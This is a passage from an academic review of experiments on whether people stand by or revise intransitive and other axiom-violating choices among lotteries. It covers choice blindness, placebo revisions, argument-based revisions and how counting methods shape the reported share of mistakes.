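The first row works like a placebo revision. The last two rows are harder to compare, because people with stronger preferences were probably more likely both to notice and to choose the same face again. The first two rows avoid this problem by including everyone. The effect did not come simply from looking longer at the rejected face. In a follow-up, 20 people who held that face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, returned to their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for 20 others whom the experimenter had deceived. With groups this small, the difference is barely statistically significant.

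Johansson and colleagues think that people infer what they like partly from what they believe they chose. They see a dilemma for anyone who believes in true preferences. People who repeat 93 percent of their choices seem to have such preferences, yet many of the same people accepted the opposite face as their own choice and then chose it. But a preference can be steady without being strong, so a person may pick the same face every time when nothing influences them and still switch under a slight influence.

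In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), a study partly by the same researchers, 80 people chose between faces on a computer. They could click a button that read "I actually prefer the other face", but they accepted 77 percent of the switched faces. This time the switches had no reliable effect on later choices. In another condition, the program forced the cursor toward the unwanted face and then displayed the wanted one. People rejected the face they had wanted in 59 percent of these cases, and they were less likely to choose it later. So the evidence that people accept switched choices is stronger than the evidence that accepting them changes later choices.

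### Choice blindness for gambles

Johansson, Hall and Chater describe an early experiment that used hypothetical gambles instead of faces, such as a 45 percent chance of losing £100 against a certain loss of £50. The exact numbers might be expected to make a switch easier to notice. The researchers reversed some of people's choices before showing them again. Very few people noticed, though the chapter gives no figure, and people were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with their own.

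Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences*, ran a larger version online with 240 people. Each person chose 63 times between a gamble on £400 and a sure amount, framed as gains for half of them and as losses for the other half. They then saw the same problems again, with a record of their earlier choices highlighted, and confirmed those choices by choosing again. The record was correct for half the participants and showed the opposite of what they had chosen for the other half. Everyone then made the choices a third time without records. The table gives the proportion of cautious preferences among people who saw false records.

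| | First round | With false records | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Losses | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

People who saw correct records changed little, ending at 0.87 for gains and 0.24 for losses. Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct risk preferences as they go, guided by their recent choices.

Confusion could produce much the same result, though. People were mostly cautious about gains and mostly bold about losses, so false records pushed both groups toward the middle. Random answers would also have moved them toward the middle, at about 0.5. The false records must often have looked strange. Someone who had preferred a 1 percent chance of £400 to a sure £0.40, but a sure £7.60 to that same chance, would have seen a record showing the reverse in both cases. Kusev and colleagues do not report how many people noticed, and they paid everyone a flat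 £1, so participants lost nothing by going along with the records.

### Standing by a choice is also an answer

Seeing a record of a choice can therefore make a person more inclined to defend it, even when the record is false. This weakens the evidence from revision stages, whether people keep their cycles or give them up. The participants in Bonn who kept their cycles had just read a reminder of what they had chosen. Some may have reasoned that they must like the long shot because they had taken it over the certain amount. The participants in Ohio who gave up their cycles had seen the rule beside their choices, and some may have formed a ranking to fit the rule. Both groups were responding to what the experimenter showed them, so their responses need not reveal what they wanted before.

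An experimenter could measure how much the shown record of their choices influences people by telling some who had chosen transitively that they had chosen in a cycle. If these people stood by the false cycle about as often as others stand by real ones, standing by a cycle would be poor evidence that anyone had meant to choose that way.

The comparison with choice blindness is limited, because people who received the wrong photograph did not know about the switch, whereas a person looking at her own cycle can see a conflict between real choices. Strong preferences also seem to make people less prone to choice blindness. Kusev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jason Somerville and Féidhlim McGowan in which children with a strong preference for a particular chocolate were likely to notice a switch.

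### Why a revised choice may still count

Nielsen and Rehbeck trust revised choices over original ones because people know more when they revise. That is plainly right for the microscope buyer, who learns about the microscopes by seeing all three. But a person who revises a cycle of choices between lotteries usually learns only how her choices relate to each other, and that does not tell her which choice to change.

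One can also accept that people construct preferences and still take a revised choice seriously. Someone who has never thought about whether to take a long shot may form a view by thinking about it now, and that view can guide her better than her first impulse. Gilboa's test does not require her to have held it before. But if her revised choice deserves respect because she thought about it, a quick click to end the conflict does not deserve the same respect. Even a considered ranking shows only what she wants now, not what her earlier choices meant.

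Defenders of the mistake view can also point out that people are selective about what they accept. In Ohio, participants often changed their lotteries to fit transitivity but rarely or never to fit the control rule. In the choice-blindness experiment by Vogel and colleagues, people rejected 73 percent of unwanted faces when the cursor had visibly gone astray. This selectiveness is good evidence that many people approve of transitivity itself, but weaker evidence that they had a ranking all along, because a person with no ranking can still want her choices to be transitive and build a ranking to make them so.

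### Telling discovery from construction

One test is to bring people back some weeks later and give them the same choices with no reminder. If someone returns to their original intransitive choices, their revised answer probably depended on the revision screen. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argues that constructed preferences often leave no trace and have little effect on later decisions, so he would expect this result if the person had made up the ranking on the spot.

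Even if the new ranking lasts, she might have constructed it. Vogel and colleagues cite evidence that preference changes from choice blindness can persist for at least a week. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and others in which people chose between holiday destinations they believed had flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, and some of these changes remained up to three years later.

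An experimenter could also give people new triples of lotteries after they revise. If they then made fewer intransitive choices than similar people who had not revised, they would seem to have adopted transitivity as a rule of their own. But people can learn to choose consistently without discovering what they wanted in the first triple.

Better evidence would come from choices made before the revision. Suppose a woman makes each choice ten times on different days, taking A over B nine times, B over C eight times and A over C seven times. If she has a settled ranking and sometimes errs, that ranking is A, B, C. On a day when she takes C over A but otherwise chooses as usual, her choices will form a cycle. When shown the cycle, she should reverse the choice of C over A if revision uncovers her ranking, but she might as easily reverse either of the others if revision creates one. An experimenter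 could test many such people and check whether their revised rankings match their earlier majority choices more than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

Tversky's repeated questions provided the data for the first half of this test, but he did not ask his participants to revise their choices. Participants in Ohio and Bonn did revise theirs, but within a single session and with too few repeated answers to show which ranking, if any, they had beforehand.

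## Whether the way the conflict is shown decides the answer

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study in Ohio, people who saw a cycle in their own choices usually changed a choice. In Herweg and colleagues' study in Bonn, more people clearly stood by their cycles than gave them up. The studies also differed in how much people were told. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained why the choices conflicted with the rule, while Herweg and colleagues showed people both and left them to notice the conflict.

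If people revise their choices more when researchers tell them more, they may be seeing the conflict better or feeling more pressure to remove it. Slovic and Tversky argued in 1974 that an experimenter can't easily clarify the conflict without adding pressure, because anything that helps people understand a rule's appeal also hints that they should follow it. It is therefore useful to start with experiments that tell people nothing.

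### Asking again and saying nothing

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people at St Andrews and Bonn the same 15 choices among lotteries five times. Nine of the choices were between two lotteries, and these nine pairs formed five triples on which people could break transitivity. A random draw picked one of each person's 75 decisions for payment. People could also decline to choose, which cost them half a pound or half a euro if the draw picked that decision. Nobody told them how their lotteries had turned out or that any of their answers conflicted.

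In the first round, 77 people (25 percent) broke transitivity at least once. The number fell in every round, to 36 (12 percent) in the last. The share of people who violated independence fell less, from 32 to 25 percent, and that drop could be due to chance.

Memory can't explain the improvement, because people who repeated their first answers would have repeated their cycles too. Participants may have worked out what they wanted, or they may have settled on a shortcut such as always taking the safer lottery, which also produces a ranking. The median time per decision fell from 16 seconds to 6, which fits either explanation.

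Dohmen and Gerasimou also counted it as a violation if someone chose x over y and y over z but declined to choose between x and z. The share of people who declined at least once stayed at 15 or 16 percent throughout, so declining does not explain the fall.

The most violations came from these three lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Chance of 20 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
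| Safe | 10% | 60% | 30% | 12 |
| Middle | 15% | 50% | 35% | 12 |
| Risky | 25% | 30% | 45% | 12 |

The three lotteries in the table all pay the same on average, so a person who dislikes risk should rank them safe, middle, risky, and a person who likes risk should rank them the other way round. People broke transitivity in 136 of 1,540 tests on these lotteries (9 percent), but in only 1 percent of tests on a triple in which one lottery was plainly worse than the other two. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that some people were indifferent among the lotteries in the table.

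Dohmen and Gerasimou also combined each person's answers from all five rounds and found that nobody had kept to one cycle throughout. This is evidence against stable cyclic preferences, at least for these lotteries. But they had not designed the lotteries to arouse regret, so the result is only weak evidence about people who might choose in cycles because of it.

Earlier experiments with repeated choices found a similar but weaker pattern. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several and reports that people's choices usually move toward expected utility theory, which assumes both transitivity and independence. Substantial violations typically remained, and in some experiments choices moved this way only when people saw how their gambles turned out. The economist Charles Plott interprets such results as people discovering preferences they already had.

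Breig and Feldman (2024), in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, studied what happens when people can also change their earlier answers. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2021 draft in which participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. An index of consistency with expected utility rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the way to a perfect score of 1.

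Offering a revision has an advantage over asking a third time. Someone who can't decide between two lotteries may hedge by choosing each once. She has much less reason to do this when a revised answer replaces the old one for payment, as it did here. But the index doesn't separate transitivity from the theory's other requirements, so it can't show whether people removed cycles from their choices.

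Sometimes people need only a few more seconds to correct their choices. Alexia Gaudeul and Paolo Crosetto let participants keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. Participants' first choices showed the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes the option that beats it more popular, but their final choices did not, even though no one had explained that the extra option was irrelevant.

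Asking people to write down their reasons also gives them no outside advice. Benjamin and colleagues found two studies of risky choice that did this, both testing whether the wording of a problem changes people's answers. Writing reasons eliminated the effect of wording in one experiment and reduced it in three others. But people who have to justify themselves do worse on some kinds of task, so writing reasons doesn't always improve a choice.

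### Why a revision needs a placebo

Answers that shift without prompting are a problem for revision stages. Suppose that 1,000 people all have transitive preferences over three lotteries but answer one question in ten wrongly. By the formula given earlier, about 90 of them will choose in a cycle. If the experimenter asks everyone again and people err at the same rate, about 90 will again choose in a cycle, but only about eight of them will have done so the first time.

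An experimenter who follows up only the first 90 will see 91 percent of the cycles disappear and may conclude that people reject them, but she will miss the 82 or so new cycles among people who had none before. Even people who choose by flipping coins will lose three quarters of their cycles in such a follow-up. The fall that Dohmen and Gerasimou found doesn't come from this kind of selection, because they counted violations among everyone in every round.

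Most revision stages include only people whose choices conflicted. Placebo revisions, in which people reconsider choices that did not conflict, provide a comparison. If people change these choices nearly as often as conflicting ones, the conflict did little to prompt the changes.

How often people change their minds for no reason depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants switched lotteries on about 18 percent of the pairs between their first and last rounds. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to revise with their earlier answers on the screen, and people changed them only 1.9 percent of the time in placebo cases. The rate in Bonn was also very low. So people who can see what they chose rarely change it without a reason, though they may keep a mistake they would have corrected if they had answered afresh.

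A placebo is still an imperfect comparison, because people who chose consistently probably had firmer preferences than those who didn't. People whose choices conflicted may therefore change their answers for no good reason more often than the placebo rate suggests.

### Showing the conflict without naming a rule

Benjamin and colleagues showed people their conflicts without stating any axiom. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. At age 35, an investor picks a safe or a risky investment. If she picks the risky one, she chooses again at age 50 between a safer and a riskier option, once for if the market has gone well and once for if it has gone badly. This makes five complete plans.

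The students chose among these plans in seven formats, including a branching diagram, a two-stage lottery and a single lottery with the odds already worked out. Six of the study's seven axioms required people to choose the same way in two formats that described the same problem, and the seventh was transitivity. In three of the formats, students chose between every pair of the five plans, so their choices could form cycles. Their choices didn't affect their pay, which was $40.25 per session.

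When a student had chosen differently in two formats, the researchers showed her both answers and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. They also mixed placebo cases in with the conflicts.

The researchers treated cycles differently. A student whose choices formed a cycle read that, given her choices so far, the researchers "could not figure out how to rank" the options. She could rank the options herself or tick a box to say that she didn't want to.

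The main results come from the 237 students who took part twice, two to four weeks apart. They saw 591 screens about cycles and gave a ranking on 431 of them, or 73 percent. When their answers conflicted across formats, they made the answers agree 46 percent of the time.

The 73 percent probably overstates how many students rejected a cycle. The screen began with a statement that it is sometimes possible to rank options, which suggests that the researchers wanted a ranking. Any ranking removes the cycle, so a student could not rethink her choices and still end up with one. Students who thought two plans were equally good were told to put them in any order, and those who did counted as having revised. On the other hand, ticking the box to decline took less effort than ranking three, four or five plans.

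Benjamin and colleagues included no placebo for cycles, such as asking students with transitive choices to rank the same plans and counting how often the new ranking contradicted their old choices. The 1.9 percent from the other placebos can't replace it, because those students only had to confirm an answer on the screen, and ranking several plans afresh leaves more room for accidental changes.

### People who declined to rank

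Before the students made any choices, they read about Ian Trantivi, a man on a game show whose preferences among three prizes form a cycle. When asked, 54 percent said they could imagine feeling this way about some choices. Benjamin and colleagues added the question so that students wouldn't think the researchers disapproved of cycles, though they introduced Ian as having a "weird problem".

Students who declined to rank the plans had to say why. In the 160 cases, they answered as follows:

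| Reason for not ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| They didn't know which option they preferred | 46% |
| They felt like Ian | 20% |
| They found ranking too hard | 14% |
| All the options were equally good | 15% |
| Another reason | 6% |

The 20 percent who felt like Ian account for 32 cases, about 5 percent of the 591 cycles. These are the clearest deliberate cycles in the experiment, because the students had read a plain description of a cyclic preference and said it fitted them. In Ohio, people gave up transitivity and kept their cycles in about the same share of cases, though that share is based on only two cases.

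Many more students could imagine having a cyclic preference than claimed to have one. Those who could imagine it made hardly any more cycles than the rest (the correlation was 0.07). We would expect this if most of the cycles came from slips and near-indifference.

### The violation that survived

By the end of the second session, students violated five of the six axioms about formats much less often than at the start. Under one of these axioms, for example, a person should value a two-stage lottery the same as a single lottery with the same overall odds. Students violated it in 26 percent of possible cases at first and 9 percent at the end.

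The exception was an axiom that Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices. It requires an investor's decision at age 50 to be the same whether or not she has also had to choose between the safe and the risky investment at 35. Students broke it in 13.9 percent of cases at first and in 14.2 percent at the end. (The introduction to the paper gives the exception the name of a neighboring axiom, but the detailed results show that it is this one.)

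Violations of this axiom may come from something like regret. Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which people become bolder after passing up a safe payment. But the students' revised choices became more cautious about as often as they became bolder. So some people may want the option they passed up to influence their decision, but this model doesn't accurately describe how.

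### Mistakes, changes of mind and the second visit

When students revised two conflicting answers to make them agree, Benjamin and colleagues asked them why. In 46 percent of cases, the student answered, "I made a mistake when I first chose." In 38 percent, the student said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, and in 9 percent, that some of the options were equally good. Benjamin and colleagues count the first two answers as support for the axiom, but only the first implies that the student had the preference all along.

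They did not ask students who ranked their way out of a cycle the same question. The second session gives some indirect evidence instead, because it comes close to the test of bringing people back after a few weeks. Four in five of those who returned faced different amounts of money, so they couldn't have relied on memory. A student could have made at most three cycles, one in each of the relevant formats, and the averages were:

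| | Before revising | After revising |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second session | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Most of the cycles had come back by the second session. Students made somewhat fewer, which Benjamin and colleagues attribute to their having learned to take more care. But if students had discovered a settled ranking or adopted transitivity as a rule in the first session, we would expect a larger improvement. Fewer of the conflicts between formats came back. They fell from 22 to 11 percent of the possible cases during the first session and were at 15 percent at the start of the second.

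Benjamin and colleagues also compared each student's choices across the two sessions. Students' original choices matched in 68 percent of the problems, and their revised choices matched in 72 percent. Among students who faced the same amounts both times, the rates were 73 and 78 percent. Revision therefore made choices somewhat more consistent, as we would expect if it uncovers stable preferences. But even with identical amounts, students' revised choices differed between sessions in more than a fifth of the problems.

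Benjamin and colleagues suggest that advisers could assume a client's choices are transitive, since nearly everyone's were after revision. The assumption may suit most clients, but an adviser who used it to build a ranking in one meeting might build a somewhat different one a month later.

### Arguing for and against the rule

An experimenter can also argue with people about their choices. MacCrimmon's executives read arguments on both sides before he discussed their choices with them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, later experiments of this kind focused on independence and Savage's sure-thing principle, and dropped the discussion because it might have swayed people. These later experiments show how arguments can affect choices, but not what people think of cycles.

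In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with hypothetical payments. People who violated the sure-thing principle then read a defense of it, while people who respected it read a defense of Allais's choices. When everyone chose again, violations were still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle more convincing, but most of them followed the principle in Allais's problem.

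The rating and the choice lead to opposite conclusions, so an experimenter who collected only one would have been wrong about the other. Similarly, MacCrimmon and Larsson found in 1979 that participants typically rated rules that justify breaking the axioms above the axioms, but often made choices that contradicted their own ratings.

Herbert Moskowitz, also in 1974, used real payments and gave people one argument for the independence axiom and one against it. Their choices moved only slightly toward the axiom. Vincent Eli, in a 2017 doctoral thesis, took more care to make sure that people understood. He taught participants the independence axiom, a rule based on Allais's defense of his choices, and one that produces the reverse of Allais's pattern. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have predicted.

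### The Osnabrück experiment

Slovic and Tversky's test was small, and nobody's pay depended on the answers. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated it online with 147 people, who earned €13.05 on average, including a €5 fee for taking part. As in Savage's version of the problem, most of the hundred lottery tickets paid the same amount whichever lottery a person chose. Participants each made 30 choices, including the two that could violate the sure-thing principle. They then saw those two again, with an argument against what they had chosen, and chose once more. The instructions described the argument as the view of some economists and told participants they did not have to follow it.

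| | Respected the principle afterward | Violated it afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected it at first | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Violated it at first | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

Of the 60 people who had violated the principle, 32 (53 percent) changed their choices to fit it. If the researchers had followed up only the violators, as most revision stages do, they might have concluded that most violations were mistakes. But 33 of the 87 people who had respected the principle (38 percent) changed their choices to violate it after reading the defense of Allais, so the total number who respected it hardly changed.

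Random switching can't explain all of this. Before the arguments, the violations were fairly evenly split between Allais's pattern and its reverse. Afterward, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and 11 chose the reverse. Nobody had defended the reverse pattern, and most people who started with it gave it up. People seem to have weighed the content of the arguments, since someone who just wanted to change her answers had no reason to prefer Allais's pattern.

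People were more likely to follow the defense of the principle (53 percent) than the defense of Allais (36 percent), so they did not simply obey whatever they read. In a related experiment, reading both arguments instead of only the one against their own choices made no difference to whether participants switched. But no group chose again without reading an argument, so we can't tell how many of the 65 people who changed sides would have done so anyway.

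The other 28 problems in Osnabrück included some on which people had chosen intransitively in earlier studies, but participants read no arguments about those. A similar test for cycles would show the argument from exploitation to people who had chosen in a cycle and the argument from regret to everyone else. The second group would be far larger, because most people choose transitively. If even a modest share of them found regret a good reason to prefer a cycle, there could be more cycles at the end of the experiment than at the start. Until someone runs such a test, we can't assume that arguments would leave cycles as stable as they left violations of the sure-thing principle.

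### When methods of finding mistakes disagree

Revision stages are one way to identify choices that a person would be better off changing. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three other ways in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, using experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew exactly what the person wanted and made no errors would have chosen differently.

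The three methods work as follows:

- A researcher can check whether people misunderstood the problem, and set aside the choices of those who did.
- She can ask people how confident they are and distrust the choices they are unsure of.
- She can give people tasks that look like lotteries but involve no risk, so that one answer is objectively best. If people show the same pattern there as with real lotteries, she concludes that the pattern is an error in both.

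Bernheim and colleagues applied all three methods to the common ratio effect, in which people violate independence by choosing differently after the experimenter scales down the chances of winning in both lotteries by the same factor. Checking for misunderstandings did not identify the effect as an error, but the comparison with riskless tasks did. Judging by people's confidence, the error was failing to show the effect.

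Bernheim and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to faults in the methods. People often reported low confidence because they feared an unlucky draw or had little preference about which lottery they got, not because they thought they had chosen badly. Some people mistook the riskless tasks for real gambles, and the pattern was much weaker among those who understood the tasks. The check for misunderstandings was more accurate but missed many choices that could clearly be improved.

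They did not study cycles, but their findings about confidence apply to cycles too. People often choose in cycles when lotteries are close in value, which is also when they are likely to feel unsure. So a person's low confidence in a cycle may mean only that she doesn't mind which lottery she gets.

### Comparing the studies

The experiments differ in their participants, their lotteries and what they counted, so the last column of this table does not measure the same thing in every row.

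| Study | Axiom | What people saw | Did their choices affect their pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmen and Gerasimou | Transitivity | The same problems again | Yes | People breaking the axiom fell from 25% to 12% |
| Breig and Feldman | Expected utility as a whole | Their own earlier choices | Yes | Consistency index rose from 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Herweg and colleagues | Transitivity | Their choices beside the rule | Yes | 16% of 67 people with cycles clearly gave them up |
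| Benjamin and colleagues | Six axioms about formats | Their two conflicting answers | No | 46% of conflicts resolved, 1.9% of placebos changed |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Transitivity | A request to rank the options | No | 73% of 591 cycles removed |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | Transitivity | The rule, their choices and an explanation of the conflict | Yes | 66% of 41 violations corrected |
| Moskowitz | Independence | One argument on each side | Yes | Small move toward the axiom |
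| Slovic and Tversky, first experiment | Sure-thing principle | An argument against their choices | No | Violations remained the most common pattern |
| Osnabrück experiment | Sure-thing principle | An argument against their choices | Yes | 53% of 60 violators complied, and 38% of 87 others began to violate |

People who were told more did not always revise their choices more often. For transitivity, people in Ohio, who saw the rule and an explanation, removed their cycles no more often than people at Cornell, who saw no rule. People in Bonn, who saw the rule but were not told of any conflict, revised much less often. This suggests that telling people something is wrong prompts more revision than showing them the rule.

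That would make sense if people can't easily spot a cycle for themselves, as Tversky's interviews also suggest. It would make just as much sense if people take a remark about their choices as a request to fix them. The table isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and other differences also contribute. For example, the Ohio figure covers only people who had selected transitivity as a rule, while the Bonn figure includes people who had rejected it.

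Repeating the questions leaves the least room for a demand effect, because nobody mentioned consistency. Benjamin and colleagues argue that experiments of this kind probably give a lower bound on how much people would accept the axioms if they thought harder. If so, much of the movement toward transitivity doesn't depend on pressure from the experimenter, though some participants may have guessed why they were answering the same questions five times.

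Placebos don't settle the question either, because they wouldn't detect a participant who makes her choices consistent because she thinks researchers admire consistency. The control axioms in Ohio had the same limitation. Asking people directly is unlikely to help. At Cornell, only 0.6 percent of those who made their answers consistent said they had chosen as they thought the experimenters wanted, but someone eager to make a good impression probably wouldn't admit it.

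Paying people for their choices gives them a reason to resist pressure to look consistent. But the reason is weak when they think two lotteries are almost equally good, because they lose almost nothing by picking the one that fits their other choices.

Benjamin and colleagues noticed afterward that their screens had told students that they chose one option in one question "but" another in the next. The word "but" hints at an error, and the researchers recommend "and" instead. To measure this pressure, an experimenter could randomly assign people with cycles to read "but" or "and", and have a third group read that many sensible people keep choices like theirs. If all three groups revised at about the same rate, the hints would matter little, and the high revision rates at Cornell and in Ohio would be better evidence that people don't stand by their cycles.

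## Which cycles were shown and whose answers were counted

In Ohio, people resolved two thirds of their violations of transitivity by changing their lottery choices to fit the rule. In Bonn, nearly three quarters of the clear violations were intentional. The wording of the revision screens may explain part of this gap, but the two teams also showed people different lotteries and counted different people. The picture of the rule can't explain the gap, because Herweg and colleagues drew transitivity exactly as Nielsen and Rehbeck had, though they added the ice cream example.

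### The lotteries

Both teams adapted triples of lotteries from the 1991 experiment in which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for cycles caused by regret. Each triple has a long shot, a compromise and a safer option. Their average payments were:

| Triple | Long shot | Compromise | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, first | $11.60 | $7.85 | $8.00 |
| Ohio, second | $10.95 | $6.34 | $9.00 |
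| Bonn, first | €10.70 | €10.70 | €9.00 |
| Bonn, second | €9.28 | €8.88 | €8.00 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck used new payments that made the compromise a poor choice. It pays less on average than the safer option, a sure amount, and it can leave a person with only $0.50 in one triple and $1.25 in the other. A person who makes a cycle of three options chooses each of them over one of the others, so anyone who made a cycle in Ohio chose the compromise over a lottery or sum that paid more on average.

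Bayle and colleagues think such choices were probably lapses of attention, because one option in each triple is clearly best on both average payment and downside risk. This is slightly overstated, since the long shot in the first triple can pay $6, less than the sure $8, and a very cautious person could reasonably prefer the $8. But it is hard to see why she would choose the compromise.

Regret doesn't give her a reason either. Here are the first Ohio triple and the second Bonn triple, with the payments lined up by event:

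| Ohio, first triple | 30% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $6 | $6 | $20 |
| Compromise | $0.50 | $11 | $11 |
| Sure amount | $8 | $8 | $8 |

| Bonn, second triple | 32% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | €20 | €6 | €6 | €0 |
| Compromise | €15 | €15 | €2 | €0 |
| Safer option | €10 | €10 | €10 | €0 |

Take again the woman who counts a difference of *d* as *d* × |*d*|. In Bonn, the compromise pays her €5 less than the long shot in the first event, €9 more in the second and €4 less in the third. Weighted by the probabilities, this comes to

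0.32 × (−25) + 0.24 × 81 + 0.24 × (−16) = 7.6,

so she takes the compromise. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Comparison | Ohio, first triple | Bonn, second triple |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise against long shot | −34.0 | 7.6 |
| Safer option against compromise | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Long shot against safer option | 55.2 | 24.3 |

In Bonn all three numbers are positive, so she chooses in a cycle. In Ohio she ranks the long shot first, the sure amount second and the compromise last. She would rank them the same way if she treated the lotteries as separate draws, or if she valued each payment at its square root. Regret of this kind could therefore produce a cycle in Bonn but not in Ohio.

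### The price list

Most of the Ohio violations came from a different kind of item. On six separate screens, participants chose between a lottery with a 25 percent chance of $5 and a 75 percent chance of $25, and a sure amount ranging from $14 to $16.50 in steps of 50 cents. Suppose a participant takes $14.50 over the lottery on one screen and the lottery over $15 on another. If she also prefers $15 to $14.50, as nearly everyone does, her preferences form a cycle.

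Slips can easily make answers on a list intransitive. Someone who always prefers the lottery but answers one question in ten wrongly will break transitivity on the list 40 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent on a single triple. The slip is also easy to find, because if she took the sure amount only at $15, changing that answer removes the conflict, and any other repair takes at least three changes.

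Even people who care about regret have no reason to choose this way. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, point out that regret theory satisfies a weak form of transitivity. If one option pays more than a second in every event, anyone who prefers the second to a third must also prefer the first to the third. So a person who prefers $14.50 to the lottery must also prefer $15 to it.

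Nielsen and Rehbeck's counts for each item show how much the list contributed:

| Ohio item | Violations | Changed lotteries to comply | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Changed, but still in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First triple | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second triple | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Price list | 32 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

So 78 percent of the violations came from an item on which even a defender of deliberate cycles would expect people to correct themselves. The Ohio result is good evidence that people disown this sort of inconsistency, but poor evidence about cycles that someone might have a reason to keep, because few participants made one. Even the two people who gave up transitivity did so on the first triple, where the kind of regret described above gives no reason for a cycle.

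People made more cycles with the Bonn lotteries than with the Ohio ones. Among people who had selected transitivity and saw the matrix or verbal display, 27 percent made a cycle in at least one of two triples. In Ohio, no more than 10 percent did so on the two triples there. The display doesn't explain the difference, because cycles were even more common among the 112 people in Bonn who saw the lotteries in the Ohio format. The Bonn lotteries are closer in average payment, so people there may have made more cycles because they barely cared which lottery they got.

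### Whose answers count

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave a chance to revise only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it. Bayle and colleagues count how many decisions were left at each step. Across the six axioms, the 110 participants made 1,870 decisions that could break a rule. In 1,584 of these, the person had selected the rule. They broke it in 468 of those and then resolved the conflict in 277. For transitivity alone, the corresponding numbers are 330, about 273, 41 and 29. People changed their lottery choices in 27 of the final 29 cases (93 percent), but those 29 cases are only 9 percent of the 330 tests.

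Herweg and colleagues gave everyone a chance to revise and classified people by their final answers. They argue that someone who rejects a rule, breaks it and changes nothing is the clearest example of an intentional violator, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method leaves her out. Herweg and colleagues' own method excludes people whose final answers conflict or are hard to interpret. It also counts each person once for transitivity, so someone who made two cycles and repaired only one still counted as breaking the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck would have counted that as one mistake and one unresolved conflict.

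To see how much this matters, suppose that 100 people each make one cycle and that everyone may revise. The numbers are invented.

| Selected transitivity at the start? | What they do when they see the cycle | People | Ohio method | Bonn method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Change the lotteries and keep the rule | 30 | Mistake | Mistake |
| Yes | Keep the lotteries and give up the rule | 6 | Rule given up | Intentional |
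| Yes | Change nothing | 24 | Unresolved | Unclear |
| No | Change nothing | 34 | Left out | Intentional |
| No | Change the lotteries and adopt the rule | 2 | Left out | Mistake |
| No | Change the lotteries but still don't want the rule | 4 | Left out | Unclear |

Their behavior is fixed, but the share of mistakes depends on how one counts:

| Who is in the total | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|
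| Ohio method, resolved conflicts only | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Ohio method, all conflicts | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Bonn method, clear cases only | 32 of 72 | 44% |
| Everyone who made a cycle | 32 of 100 | 32% |

A researcher could report from the same data either that five in six violations were mistakes or that most were intentional. Much of the gap comes from the 34 people who turned down the rule and changed nothing. The Ohio method leaves them out, and the Bonn method counts them all as rejecting transitivity. Some of them may have turned down the rule only because they like to choose for themselves. If half of the 34 approved of transitivity and the researcher moved them to the unclear group, the Bonn method would give 32 mistakes and 23 intentional violations, so 58 percent would be mistakes.

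In the real Bonn data, mistakes make up 27 percent of the clear violations of transitivity, or 57 percent if we count only people who had selected the rule at the start. The comparable Ohio figure is 93 percent. Without the price list it falls to 71 percent, because people changed their lotteries in five of the seven triple conflicts they resolved. With so few cases, 57 and 71 percent are not reliably different. Most of the apparent disagreement between the Bonn and Ohio results therefore disappears when we count the same kind of people and compare similar items.

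The remaining difference could be due to chance or to the revision screens. The Ohio screen stated that people's choices were inconsistent with the rule, while the Bonn screen only showed what they had chosen and which lottery the rule would have picked. The Bonn lotteries were also closer in value, so people there may not have thought it worth the effort to change their choices.

### Telling noise from preference without asking

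Both methods begin with choices that people made once or twice, so many of the cycles may have been noise. Repeating the choices can help identify which ones were. If someone with a fixed ranking errs less than half the time on each pair, her majority choices will never form a cycle, however often her single choices do.

But a majority cycle can also come from someone whose ranking keeps changing. Suppose a woman is equally likely to hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each time she chooses. She will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although she never holds a cyclic preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to deal with such cases.

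They rely on the finding that people decide more slowly, and make more errors, when two options are close in value. In their model, a person who compares x with y feels a pull *S* toward x, which is negative if it favors y. The pull varies from one occasion to the next because of noise that averages zero. She chooses x when *S* is positive, and she chooses faster the stronger the pull is in either direction. She prefers x if *S* is positive on average, and the average can be written as

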